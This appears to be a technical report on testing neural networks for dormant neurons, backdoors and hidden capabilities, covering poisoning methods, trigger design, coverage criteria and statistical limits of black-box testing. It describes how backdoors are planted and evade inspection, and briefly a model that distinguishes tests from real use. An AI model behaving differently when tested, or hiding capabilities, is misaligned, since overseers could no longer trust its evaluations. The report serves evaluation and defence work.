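# Testing neural networks for dormant components: coverage, backdoors and unused capabilities

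## What a dormant part of a neural network is, and why tests can miss it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, into other numbers, such as the probability that a photograph shows a stop sign. Instead of writing the function by hand, developers use a training procedure that adjusts its internal constants, of which a large language model has billions, until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network can contain dormant parts, which have no effect on any input the developers try. Most of these are probably harmless, but a part that had no effect in any test may still have one in use. Testing for dormant components means looking for such parts, or working out how far a set of tests can rule them out.

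### Neurons, weights and activations

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which is a short calculation. It multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds one further constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the notation of Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, layer $i$ computes

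$$a_i = \phi_i(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ the weights, $b_i$ the biases, and $\phi_i$ is the fixed function. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. The activations change with each input.

A common choice for the fixed function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum through unchanged: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU neuron can therefore be completely off. While it is off, it contributes nothing to the next layer, however large its outgoing weights are, because zero times any weight is zero.

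A network with three neurons is enough to show the problem. Its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between 0 and 1.

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.9)$$

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + 40\,h_3$$

The inputs are never negative, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ pass them on unchanged. When $h_3$ is 0, the output is $x_1 - x_2$, which lies between −1 and 1 because both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The third neuron fires only when the inputs add up to more than 1.9. These inputs form a triangle at one corner of the square of possible inputs, covering half a percent of its area. At that corner $h_3$ is only 0.1, but its weight of 40 makes the output 4.

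| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_3$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 4 |

Suppose a tester uses only inputs of at most 0.9. They add up to at most 1.8, so the sum inside $h_3$ is never above −0.1 and the neuron always outputs zero. On these inputs the network behaves exactly like one without $h_3$, or one in which the weight of 40 is 4,000 or −40. The tests range over 81% of the input square, but a million more of the same kind would add no information about $h_3$. The problem is the gap between the test distribution, the population of inputs from which the test cases come, and the deployment distribution, the population of inputs the model receives in use. If inputs in use go up to 1, the tester has missed the one region where the network does something unexpected.

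### Black-box tests and white-box methods

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also examines its weights or internal activations. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define white-box access more broadly to include permission to train the model further, and they call anything in between grey-box. They liken black-box evaluation to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Their main complaint is that there are so many possible inputs that an evaluator has to guess which ones are relevant, and the guesses tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets.

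There is still a good case for black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they should be the minimum in any audit, because they give concrete evidence about the system being audited and work across architectures. An auditor who sees the network output 4 at (1, 1) doesn't need a theory of the network to confirm that result. But the evidence covers only the inputs the auditor tried.

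Some white-box methods share this limit. A tester who records activations while running inputs of at most 0.9 through the example network learns that $h_3$ stayed at zero, which is useful, but not what it would do if it fired. The tester can work that out from the weights. Two inputs of up to 1 can add up to more than 1.9, so $h_3$ can fire, and the factor of 40 makes its effect large. Anyone can see this in a network with three neurons, but nobody can do it by eye in one with billions of weights and neurons whose inputs are the outputs of many earlier layers.

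### Three meanings of "dormant"

A part of a network is dormant if it is inactive, or has no measurable effect, on a stated set of inputs. Researchers use the word for three different things, and a method that finds one can be useless for finding another.

The simplest dormant part is a neuron that outputs zero on every test input. Liu and colleagues call a neuron active if its output is above zero and dormant if its output is zero. The third neuron in the example is dormant in this sense on all inputs up to 0.9. This definition works well for ReLU networks but poorly for many current language models, because they use smoother activation functions whose output is seldom exactly zero. Anyone counting dormant neurons in those models must first choose a threshold.

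A neuron can also fire and make almost no difference. If the weight of 40 in the example were 0.001, $h_3$ would still fire at (1, 1), but it would move the output by only one ten-thousandth. Researchers find such cases by clamping, which means holding a neuron at a fixed value, usually zero, and measuring what changes. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this on a large scale in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model. At each step they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations under study to zero, and the model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. This figure does not hold for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep.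 The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% and the largest 21.5%, compared with about 8% in the Goodfire experiment.

The experiment picks the weakest activations anew for each piece of text, so a neuron it switches off at one word may be essential at the next. It therefore doesn't show that nine in ten neurons are unnecessary. Attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another, behave the same way. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that they could zero more than 12% of the heads on average across 14 models and keep accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, within 1% of the original. They also chose different heads for each input. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head in Llama 2-7B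 that is active on computer code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia articles. When a head is dormant, nearly all its attention goes to the first token of the text, which supplies almost no content, so the head adds almost nothing. Someone who tested the model only on Wikipedia could delete the head, see no harm, and release a model that is worse at code.

The remaining meaning of "dormant" concerns behaviour and is the hardest to test for. A model may have a rule or an ability that it never shows, even though the neurons that carry it are constantly active for other purposes. Suppose every test of the example network uses two equal inputs of at most 0.95. The output is then always 0, although both $h_1$ and $h_2$ fire whenever the inputs are above zero. The tester never sees the network's main ability, which is to output the difference between two numbers.

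A backdoor can be dormant in this way. It is planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that "the trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment", since otherwise users would notice. Liu and colleagues reproduced an attack on face recognition in which the trigger is a particular pair of sunglasses. The network recognised 97.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but identified everyone who wore the sunglasses as one chosen person. The backdoor used neurons that were silent on ordinary photographs, so a search for silent neurons could find them. The same researchers then built a version of the attack that uses the same neurons for the ordinary and the planted behaviour, so a list of silent neurons does not show where the backdoor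 is.

Neurons that serve more than one purpose are common even in networks that no attacker has altered. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A test set full of Bible questions would activate that neuron often without revealing its role in questions about John the Ripper.

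A dormant capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under the tests given. One source is "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had gone through unlearning of cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An accurate low score on a cybersecurity exam would then be misleading evidence that the knowledge is gone. Casper and colleagues give the search for harmful dormant capabilities as one of the main reasons to let auditors fine-tune a model (train it a little further), which black-box access does not allow.

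### Dormant and dead

A part of a neural network is called dormant if it stayed inactive on every input tested. A neuron is dead only if it cannot activate on any input in a stated domain, and tests alone cannot prove this when the domain has infinitely many inputs, or more than anyone can run.

A claim that a neuron is dead must specify the input domain. When both inputs are between 0 and 0.9, $h_3$ is dead because the largest sum it can receive, 0.9 + 0.9 − 1.9, is negative. When the inputs range from 0 to 1, the same neuron is alive. With a bias of −2.1 instead of −1.9, it would be dead over this larger domain too, and an engineer could delete it without changing any output there. In a deep network, the largest sum that can reach a neuron is much harder to calculate, and a formal proof that the neuron is dead needs special tools.

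Published work often uses "dead" more loosely than this report does. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of varied text through the OPT family of language models, which use ReLU. They call a neuron "dead" if it never fired on that text, and in some layers of the largest model over 70% of neurons were dead in this sense. They note that these neurons either can never activate or respond to patterns so rare that none appeared in the text. In this report's terms, the neurons are dormant on those 20 million tokens and may or may not be dead. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, calls a neuron dead only on a particular sample. A high share of such neurons may point to trouble in training or to a sample that does not represent the inputs well. A reader who finds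 a count of dead neurons in a test report should therefore first check which inputs were used.

### Where dormant parts come from

Some dormant parts are by-products of ordinary training. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, a measure of how the error would shift if the weight changed slightly. When a ReLU neuron outputs zero, a slight change in its weights has no effect on the error, so the gradient is zero. If an update pushes the neuron's sum below zero for every training example, the gradient is zero for all of them, and the neuron usually stays off unless earlier layers change its inputs. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) discusses two influences on how often this happens: the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and inputs whose average is far from zero. ReLU layers produce such inputs because their outputs are never negative.

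Other parts are dormant because the subjects they respond to are rare. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the largest OPT model that each detect a handful of tokens, mostly variants of one word. One responds to "weather" in its various spellings. If the test set never mentions the weather, that neuron stays inactive even though nothing is wrong with it. An assessor should expect to find many such neurons and has no quick way to tell them from the dormant neurons that matter.

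An attacker can also plant a dormant component deliberately. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists three ways to do this: poisoning part of the training data, controlling the training procedure, or editing a finished model. The paper describes the trigger as a function $\tau$ that alters an input, for instance by adding the sunglasses to a face. The attacker wants a model $f$ that gives its normal output for a clean input $x$ but a chosen answer $y_t$ for $\tau(x)$. The direct way is to add training examples that pair $\tau(x)$ with $y_t$. In a "clean-label" attack, the poisoned examples keep their correct labels, so someone who checks the labels against the pictures finds no mismatch.

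Inspecting the training data can also fail less obviously, because poisoned examples may pass a test on their own and still create a backdoor when mixed with clean ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in small models when they added clean examples of a similar form without the trigger (*Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*). They suggest that a model links the unwanted trait to the task when task and trigger always occur together, but to the trigger when clean examples show the task without the trait. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under the triggering instruction was 7% after training on the poisoned examples alone, about the same as before training, and 16% when they made up a fifth of the mixture.

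An attacker can also plant the dormant part in the network's structure instead of its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes extra branches of computation that stay inactive until a trigger arrives and then override the normal result. Some of them slightly bias the output even without the trigger, so whether a branch has "no measurable effect" depends partly on how finely the tester measures.

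The third neuron in the example might be an accident of training, a sensible response to the rare case in which both inputs are near their maximum, or the work of an attacker who chose $x_1 + x_2 > 1.9$ as the trigger. The weights are the same in each case, but by definition only the last is a backdoor. An assessor can often establish what a dormant part would do without knowing why it is there.

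In practice, an assessor first works out what failure rate the existing test results can rule out, then measures which parts of the network the tests exercised. The next step is to examine the neurons that did not activate and search for inputs that trigger rare behaviour. If the model may have abilities it does not show by default, the assessor can use elicitation, which means prompting, training or altering the model to bring them out. The assessor also scans the weights and activations for signs of hidden behaviour, and finally attempts a formal proof if the network is small enough or the question narrow enough.

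## How much a run of clean test results shows

A tester who runs a thousand inputs through a network and sees nothing wrong has learned something about how often the network misbehaves. A short calculation shows how much, provided the tester draws each input independently from the test distribution and would recognise the misbehaviour.

### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that one input from the test distribution brings out the behaviour. A single test misses it with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Because the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all $m$ tests miss it is

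$$(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For small $\varepsilon$ this is almost exactly $e^{-m\varepsilon}$. What counts is therefore the product $m\varepsilon$, the number of times the behaviour should turn up in the test run on average. If that number is 1, the tests still miss the behaviour 37% of the time. If it is 3, they miss it 5% of the time. To bring the chance of a miss down to a chosen level $\eta$, it is enough to run

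$$m = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

tests. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works this out for a behaviour that one input in a thousand brings out. It first appears after 1,000 tests on average. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it should run 2,996 tests, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. The formula errs very slightly on the safe side, since 2,995 tests would do for 95%.

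In the example network, $h_3$ fires on half a percent of the input square, so $\varepsilon = 0.005$ if the test inputs cover the square evenly. A hundred tests miss it with probability $0.995^{100}$, or 61%. The tester needs about 600 for a 95% chance of making it fire at least once.

The relevant $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a failure that the tester can recognise, because a test can make the dormant component fire without the tester noticing. A tester who knows that the right answer is $x_1 - x_2$ will spot any departure from it. One who checks only that the output lies between −1 and 1 will notice a failure only when the output exceeds 1, which happens on 0.28% of inputs, and so needs about 1,060 tests.

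Independence between tests matters just as much. If a tester picks six inputs at random and tries a hundred tiny variations of each, the 600 tests still have a chance close to $0.995^6$, or 97%, of missing $h_3$. Testing a chatbot with a thousand rewordings of one question has the same weakness.

### The rule of three

In practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$. The tester has a clean run of $n$ tests and wants to know how common the behaviour could still be. The usual answer comes from running the calculation backwards, to find the $\varepsilon$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting $(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05$ gives

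$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: if an event never occurred in $n$ independent trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its probability is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without a single complication, for series of more than 30 patients.

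Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group. Applying it to subgroups of prompts is useful when reading a model's test report. If 100,000 clean tests include only 150 in Welsh, the upper bound is 0.003% for the whole test distribution but 2% for Welsh prompts.

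The 95% figure means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ may not be 95%, because it also depends on which rates were plausible before the tests.

The bound is an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a dye for medical imaging that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients and none of them reacts. By the rule of three, the new dye's risk could be as high as 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old dye. If the new dye were exactly as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The clean record is evidence, but it can't settle whether the new dye is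 safer than the old one.

### Test runs and daily traffic

The table compares the number of tests with the traffic of a widely used model. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The last column assumes the behaviour is exactly as common in use as in testing.

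| Probability per input, $\varepsilon$ | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that 100,000 tests miss it | Average occurrences in 2.5 billion messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 300 | practically 0 | 25 million |
| $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | practically 0 | 2.5 million |
| $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | 0.005% | 250,000 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 37% | 25,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 90% | 2,500 |
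| $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 99% | 250 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 99.9% | 25 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 99.99% | 2.5 |

A behaviour triggered by one input in a million has a nine in ten chance of not appearing in 100,000 tests, and would then appear 2,500 times a day in use. The figures in the last column are probably too low by now. ChatGPT had just over 700 million weekly users at the time of UNU's figure, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives the number in its title for July 2026. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use the service more often the longer they have been using it.

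Suppose a model receives 2.5 billion messages a day, and its developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs less than once a day on average. By the rule of three, the developer would need 7.5 billion clean tests, equal to three days of the model's entire traffic. Methods for estimating probabilities too small to sample directly are covered later, with the search for rare behaviour.

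### Rare in testing, common in use

The analysis so far assumes that the behaviour is equally common in the test distribution and the deployment distribution. If it isn't, the tester needs a second number, $\delta$, for its probability in deployment. A clean test run limits $\varepsilon$, the probability in the test distribution, but may not limit $\delta$.

The example network with test inputs of at most 0.9 is the extreme case. For $h_3$, $\varepsilon$ is 0, so $(1-0)^m$ is 1 for any $m$ and no number of tests is enough. A million clean results give an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is correct for inputs up to 0.9. But if the inputs in use are spread evenly over the whole square, $h_3$ fires on 5,000 in a million. Without looking at the weights, the tester can't rule out that the network fails on every input outside the tested region, which contains 19% of the inputs in use.

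Even without an attacker, a user's inputs can differ greatly from the test data. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very few snowy roads. For a customer in a snowy region, nearly every trip falls outside what the tests covered, so $\delta$ is close to 1 for that customer even if it is small for the average driver. Another example is a language model tested mostly on polite prompts, when some of its users write abusively all the time. Conventional software has a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one.

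An attacker who plants a backdoor creates the mismatch on purpose, by choosing a trigger that testers are unlikely to use and supplying it after release. A model that can distinguish a test from real use could produce the same mismatch without an attacker.

More tests of the same kind are a poor remedy. If a behaviour has a probability of one in a million in testing and one in ten in use, the tester needs 3 million test inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, but only about 30 inputs drawn from real use. Such inputs may not exist before release, and an attacker waiting for the right moment won't have sent the trigger yet. But if a developer has records of real use, even a small random sample of them can reveal more than a very large benchmark.

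### A lower bound on the tester's error

Srivastava proves a limit on how well a passive tester can estimate a model's risk in use, whatever method the tester uses to analyse the results. A passive tester draws $m$ independent inputs from the test distribution and sees only the model's outputs.

The proof compares two models. One is safe. The other is unsafe, and gives exactly the same outputs as the safe one except on a set of trigger inputs. These triggers have probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, which measures how bad it is. If $\ell_0$ is the average loss on ordinary inputs, $\ell_1$ the average loss on triggers and $p$ the probability of a trigger in use, the risk in use is

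$$R = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0$$

The safe model has no triggers, so its risk is $\ell_0$. If $L = \ell_1 - \ell_0$, the two models' risks differ by at least $\delta L$, and the tester's task reduces to determining which model they are testing.

A single test can tell them apart only if it happens to hit a trigger, which has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ tests does so. In that case the results are identical for both models, and no analysis of them can do better than a coin toss. The tester still has to write down one number for the risk. Either it lies nearer to the risk of the safe model or nearer to that of the unsafe one, and if it is on the wrong side, it is off by at least half the difference, $\delta L/2$. A coin toss lands on the wrong side half the time, which brings in another factor of one half. For any method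 of estimation, the average error on at least one of the two models is therefore at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For example, a trigger might have a probability of one in a million in testing ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$) and one in ten in use ($\delta = 0.1$). If ordinary outputs have a loss of 0 and triggered ones a loss of 1, then $L = 1$ and the risk is the share of inputs on which the model fails. After 100,000 tests, the bound on the tester's average error is $0.025 \times 0.905$, or about 0.023. This is large, because the tester is trying to distinguish a risk of 0 from a risk of 0.1. Applied to the same 100,000 clean results, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the test distribution but more than 3,000 times too low for use.

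If anything, the bound understates the tester's error. When the results contain no information, any estimate between the two risks is wrong by $\delta L/2$ on average over the two models, which is twice the figure in the formula. The bound falls as testing continues, to about 0.009 after a million tests and about one in a million after ten million, because by then the tests have almost certainly hit a trigger. Black-box testing can therefore still be useful, but the result is a serious obstacle while $m\varepsilon$ is small, that is, while the tests have had little chance of hitting a trigger.

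### Testers who choose their inputs

Good testers usually choose some inputs themselves rather than only sampling from the test distribution. An adaptive tester chooses each input after seeing the network's earlier outputs, and may go outside that distribution. In the example network, a tester who thinks to try the four corners of the square finds the output of 4 at (1, 1) within four queries.

Srivastava also proves a bound for adaptive testers, but it is far weaker. To defeat a tester who looks for patterns, the proof uses triggers that have none. A hash function, which is a rule that scrambles its input, assigns each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with a number below $\varepsilon$ are the triggers. The proof picks this function at random from a family with a special property: knowing the numbers of all earlier queries gives no information about the number of the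 next one. Each new query therefore hits a trigger with probability $\varepsilon$, however cleverly the tester chooses it, and the chance that any of $m$ queries does so is at most $m\varepsilon$. If none does, the tester has again seen nothing that separates the two models. The resulting bound on the average error in the worst case is

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the earlier numbers, this is about 0.0000002, 100,000 times smaller than the bound for the passive tester, because $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$. Triggers scattered without a pattern are hard for the tester to find, but users rarely hit them either. Averaged over the choice of hash function, the probability of a trigger is $\varepsilon$ under every distribution of inputs, including the deployment distribution.

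This is why the proof does not guarantee a large gap between testing and use against an adaptive tester. A trigger can be rare in testing and common in use only if the inputs in use share something that the test inputs lack, such as snow or a pair of sunglasses. A tester can try to guess what it is, but the guess may fail, so a face recognition system is not safe just because a tester could have thought of the right sunglasses. Srivastava does obtain a large gap by assuming that whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a cryptographic secret, a possibility discussed in a later section.

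Both bounds are worst-case results. They show that there are models no black-box tester can assess accurately with too few queries, but Srivastava notes that they do not imply that ordinary trained models are like this. They also assume that the unsafe model matches the safe one on every input outside the trigger set, whereas a real backdoor may affect some of those inputs too. Some of the architectural backdoors described earlier slightly bias the output even when the trigger is absent, and a tester with a clean copy to compare against might detect that bias without finding the trigger. According to Srivastava, it is not yet known whether any testing strategy achieves the accuracy that the bounds leave open.

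### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear reactors faced the same arithmetic long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Civil aircraft regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing could not show that software met such a target.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester running one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate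 of the failure rate.

Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the failure data of a real program and extended it to their reliability target. The curve implied that reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, so an engineer who wants to be sure of the repaired program has to test it again. The same applies to a neural network trained further after a failed test, because its earlier clean results belong to a different checkpoint (saved set of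 weights).

Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion by another route. They asked how long a program will go on working after a period $t_0$ without failure. If the assessor has no other information about the failure rate, and treats all rates as equally plausible at the start, the chance of surviving a further period $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

When $t = t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting a million. If we count messages instead of hours, a chatbot with 100,000 clean tests has an even chance of getting through the next 100,000 messages without failing. In mid-2025, ChatGPT received that many messages about every three and a half seconds.

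Butler and Finelli were writing about control systems that handle ten or more inputs a second and that a tester can't run much faster than real time. They calculated that if a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would reveal one failure on average. A language model is closer to this favourable case, since a developer can run many copies at once, and a service that handles 29,000 messages a second could get through 3 billion tests in little more than a day. But a person or program must then judge 3 billion answers, and Butler and Finelli had already noted that checking a result often takes longer than producing it. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made far more testing possible. They added that testing is then also limited by how far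 the test equipment, and the method for telling right answers from wrong ones, can be trusted. If an automatic judge always misses a certain kind of failure, billions of tests will not reveal it.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level. Yet *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

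### What other evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something beyond the test results, such as how similar systems have behaved or how this one works. A Bayesian analysis can take this knowledge into account. The assessor expresses it as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the tests, and then updates the prior with the results.

Winkler and colleagues assume that doctors expect the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, at 0.15%, and are 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, those doctors can be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 1.8% from the same 167 patients.

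Choosing a prior meant to express ignorance does not avoid the problem, because statisticians use several such priors, and they give very different bounds when the data contain no failures. For the 167 patients, the 95% bound can be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on the prior. A reader who finds a Bayesian bound in a test report should therefore ask to see the prior.

A deliberately pessimistic figure isn't always the cautious choice either. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive for a metabolic disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. If the test's false-alarm rate equalled the rule-of-three bound, the chance that she had the disorder was only about 2%. With their best estimate of that rate, it was about 5%. Likewise, if a backdoor scanner has never raised a false alarm,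 assuming the highest false-alarm rate that its record allows makes it easier to dismiss a real detection.

How much a prior can contribute depends on what supports it. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants to conclude, after a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, that it has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. The assessor must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

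A good record is weaker evidence than it looks that a development method will succeed again. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds the next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. This calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A long line of well-behaved neural networks is also poor evidence about one that an attacker may have altered.

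Knowledge of a system's design can justify more confidence than testing alone, provided that the knowledge is correct. Butler and Finelli examine a then-popular idea in which three teams write the same program separately and the majority answer wins. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion. No feasible test could show a failure rate that low, but the calculation depends on independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs each, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood develop an approach for systems with two different channels that does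 not require working out how the channels' failures depend on each other.

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that a proof or a thorough analysis of the design is evidence for a program's "probability of perfection", the probability that it contains no faults at all. It is not direct evidence for a particular failure rate, such as one in a billion. They also objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from their earlier paper, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In their view, the limit depends on the system, what is known about similar systems, and how much testing the developer can do.

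Another option is to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on such an extreme figure. Under draft guidance for British nuclear power stations, cited in the 1993 paper, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Operators then need separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further.

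## Measuring which parts of a network the tests exercised

The rule of three gives the same bound for any thousand clean tests, whether they exercised most of the network or only the same small part of it. A coverage criterion distinguishes such test sets by measuring how many of the network's parts or states the tests exercised, usually as a percentage. The idea comes from ordinary software, where it is easier to apply.

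### Coverage of ordinary code

Statement coverage is the share of a program's instructions that ran at least once during the tests. Branch coverage also measures whether each decision, such as an "if", went both ways. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) mentions a standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage at two of its criticality levels.

A programmer could write the example network as an ordinary program. One line would set $y$ to $x_1 - x_2$, and if $x_1 + x_2$ is above 1.9, the next would add 40 times the excess to $y$. Tests with inputs of at most 0.9 never run the addition. A statement coverage tool would flag it, and the tester could see from the condition on that line which inputs to try.

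The actual network's code has no such line. It does the same arithmetic for every input, and the numbers 1.9 and 40 are stored as data. A single test therefore runs every instruction, and would still do so if someone replaced all the weights with random numbers. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that one randomly chosen input gave 100% code coverage in most of the systems they tested, although it activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

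Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a stricter criterion that aviation guidance applies to the most critical software. It deals with decisions that combine several conditions, and requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use the decision "($a > 3$ or $b = 0$) and $c \neq 4$" as an example. Four tests are enough:

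| Test | $a > 3$ | $b = 0$ | $c \neq 4$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes, so changing that condition alone can change the outcome. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. Tests 1 and 2 are enough to make each condition and the decision true once and false once, but they differ in all three conditions, so they don't show whether each condition can change the outcome by itself.

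### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of instructions. If $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the set of tests and $\mathrm{out}(n, x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on test $x$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{there is an } x \in T \text{ with } \mathrm{out}(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

The only setting is the threshold $t$, which is often 0. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" where it should have "there is", and at least one later paper copies it. That version would count only neurons that fire on every test, so adding tests could never raise the coverage. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the intended definition.

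In the example network, tests with inputs of at most 0.9 activate $h_1$ and $h_2$ but not $h_3$, so neuron coverage is 2/3, a useful warning that $h_3$ is untested. If the tester adds the input (0.951, 0.95), the sum is 1.901, $h_3$ is 0.001, and neuron coverage rises to 3/3. The output is 0.041, where $x_1 - x_2$ would be 0.001, but a tester who checks only that the output lies between −1 and 1 will not notice the difference. The tests still haven't included (1, 1), where the output is 4. Neuron coverage doesn't reveal this gap because it records only whether each neuron fired, not how strongly or with what effect.

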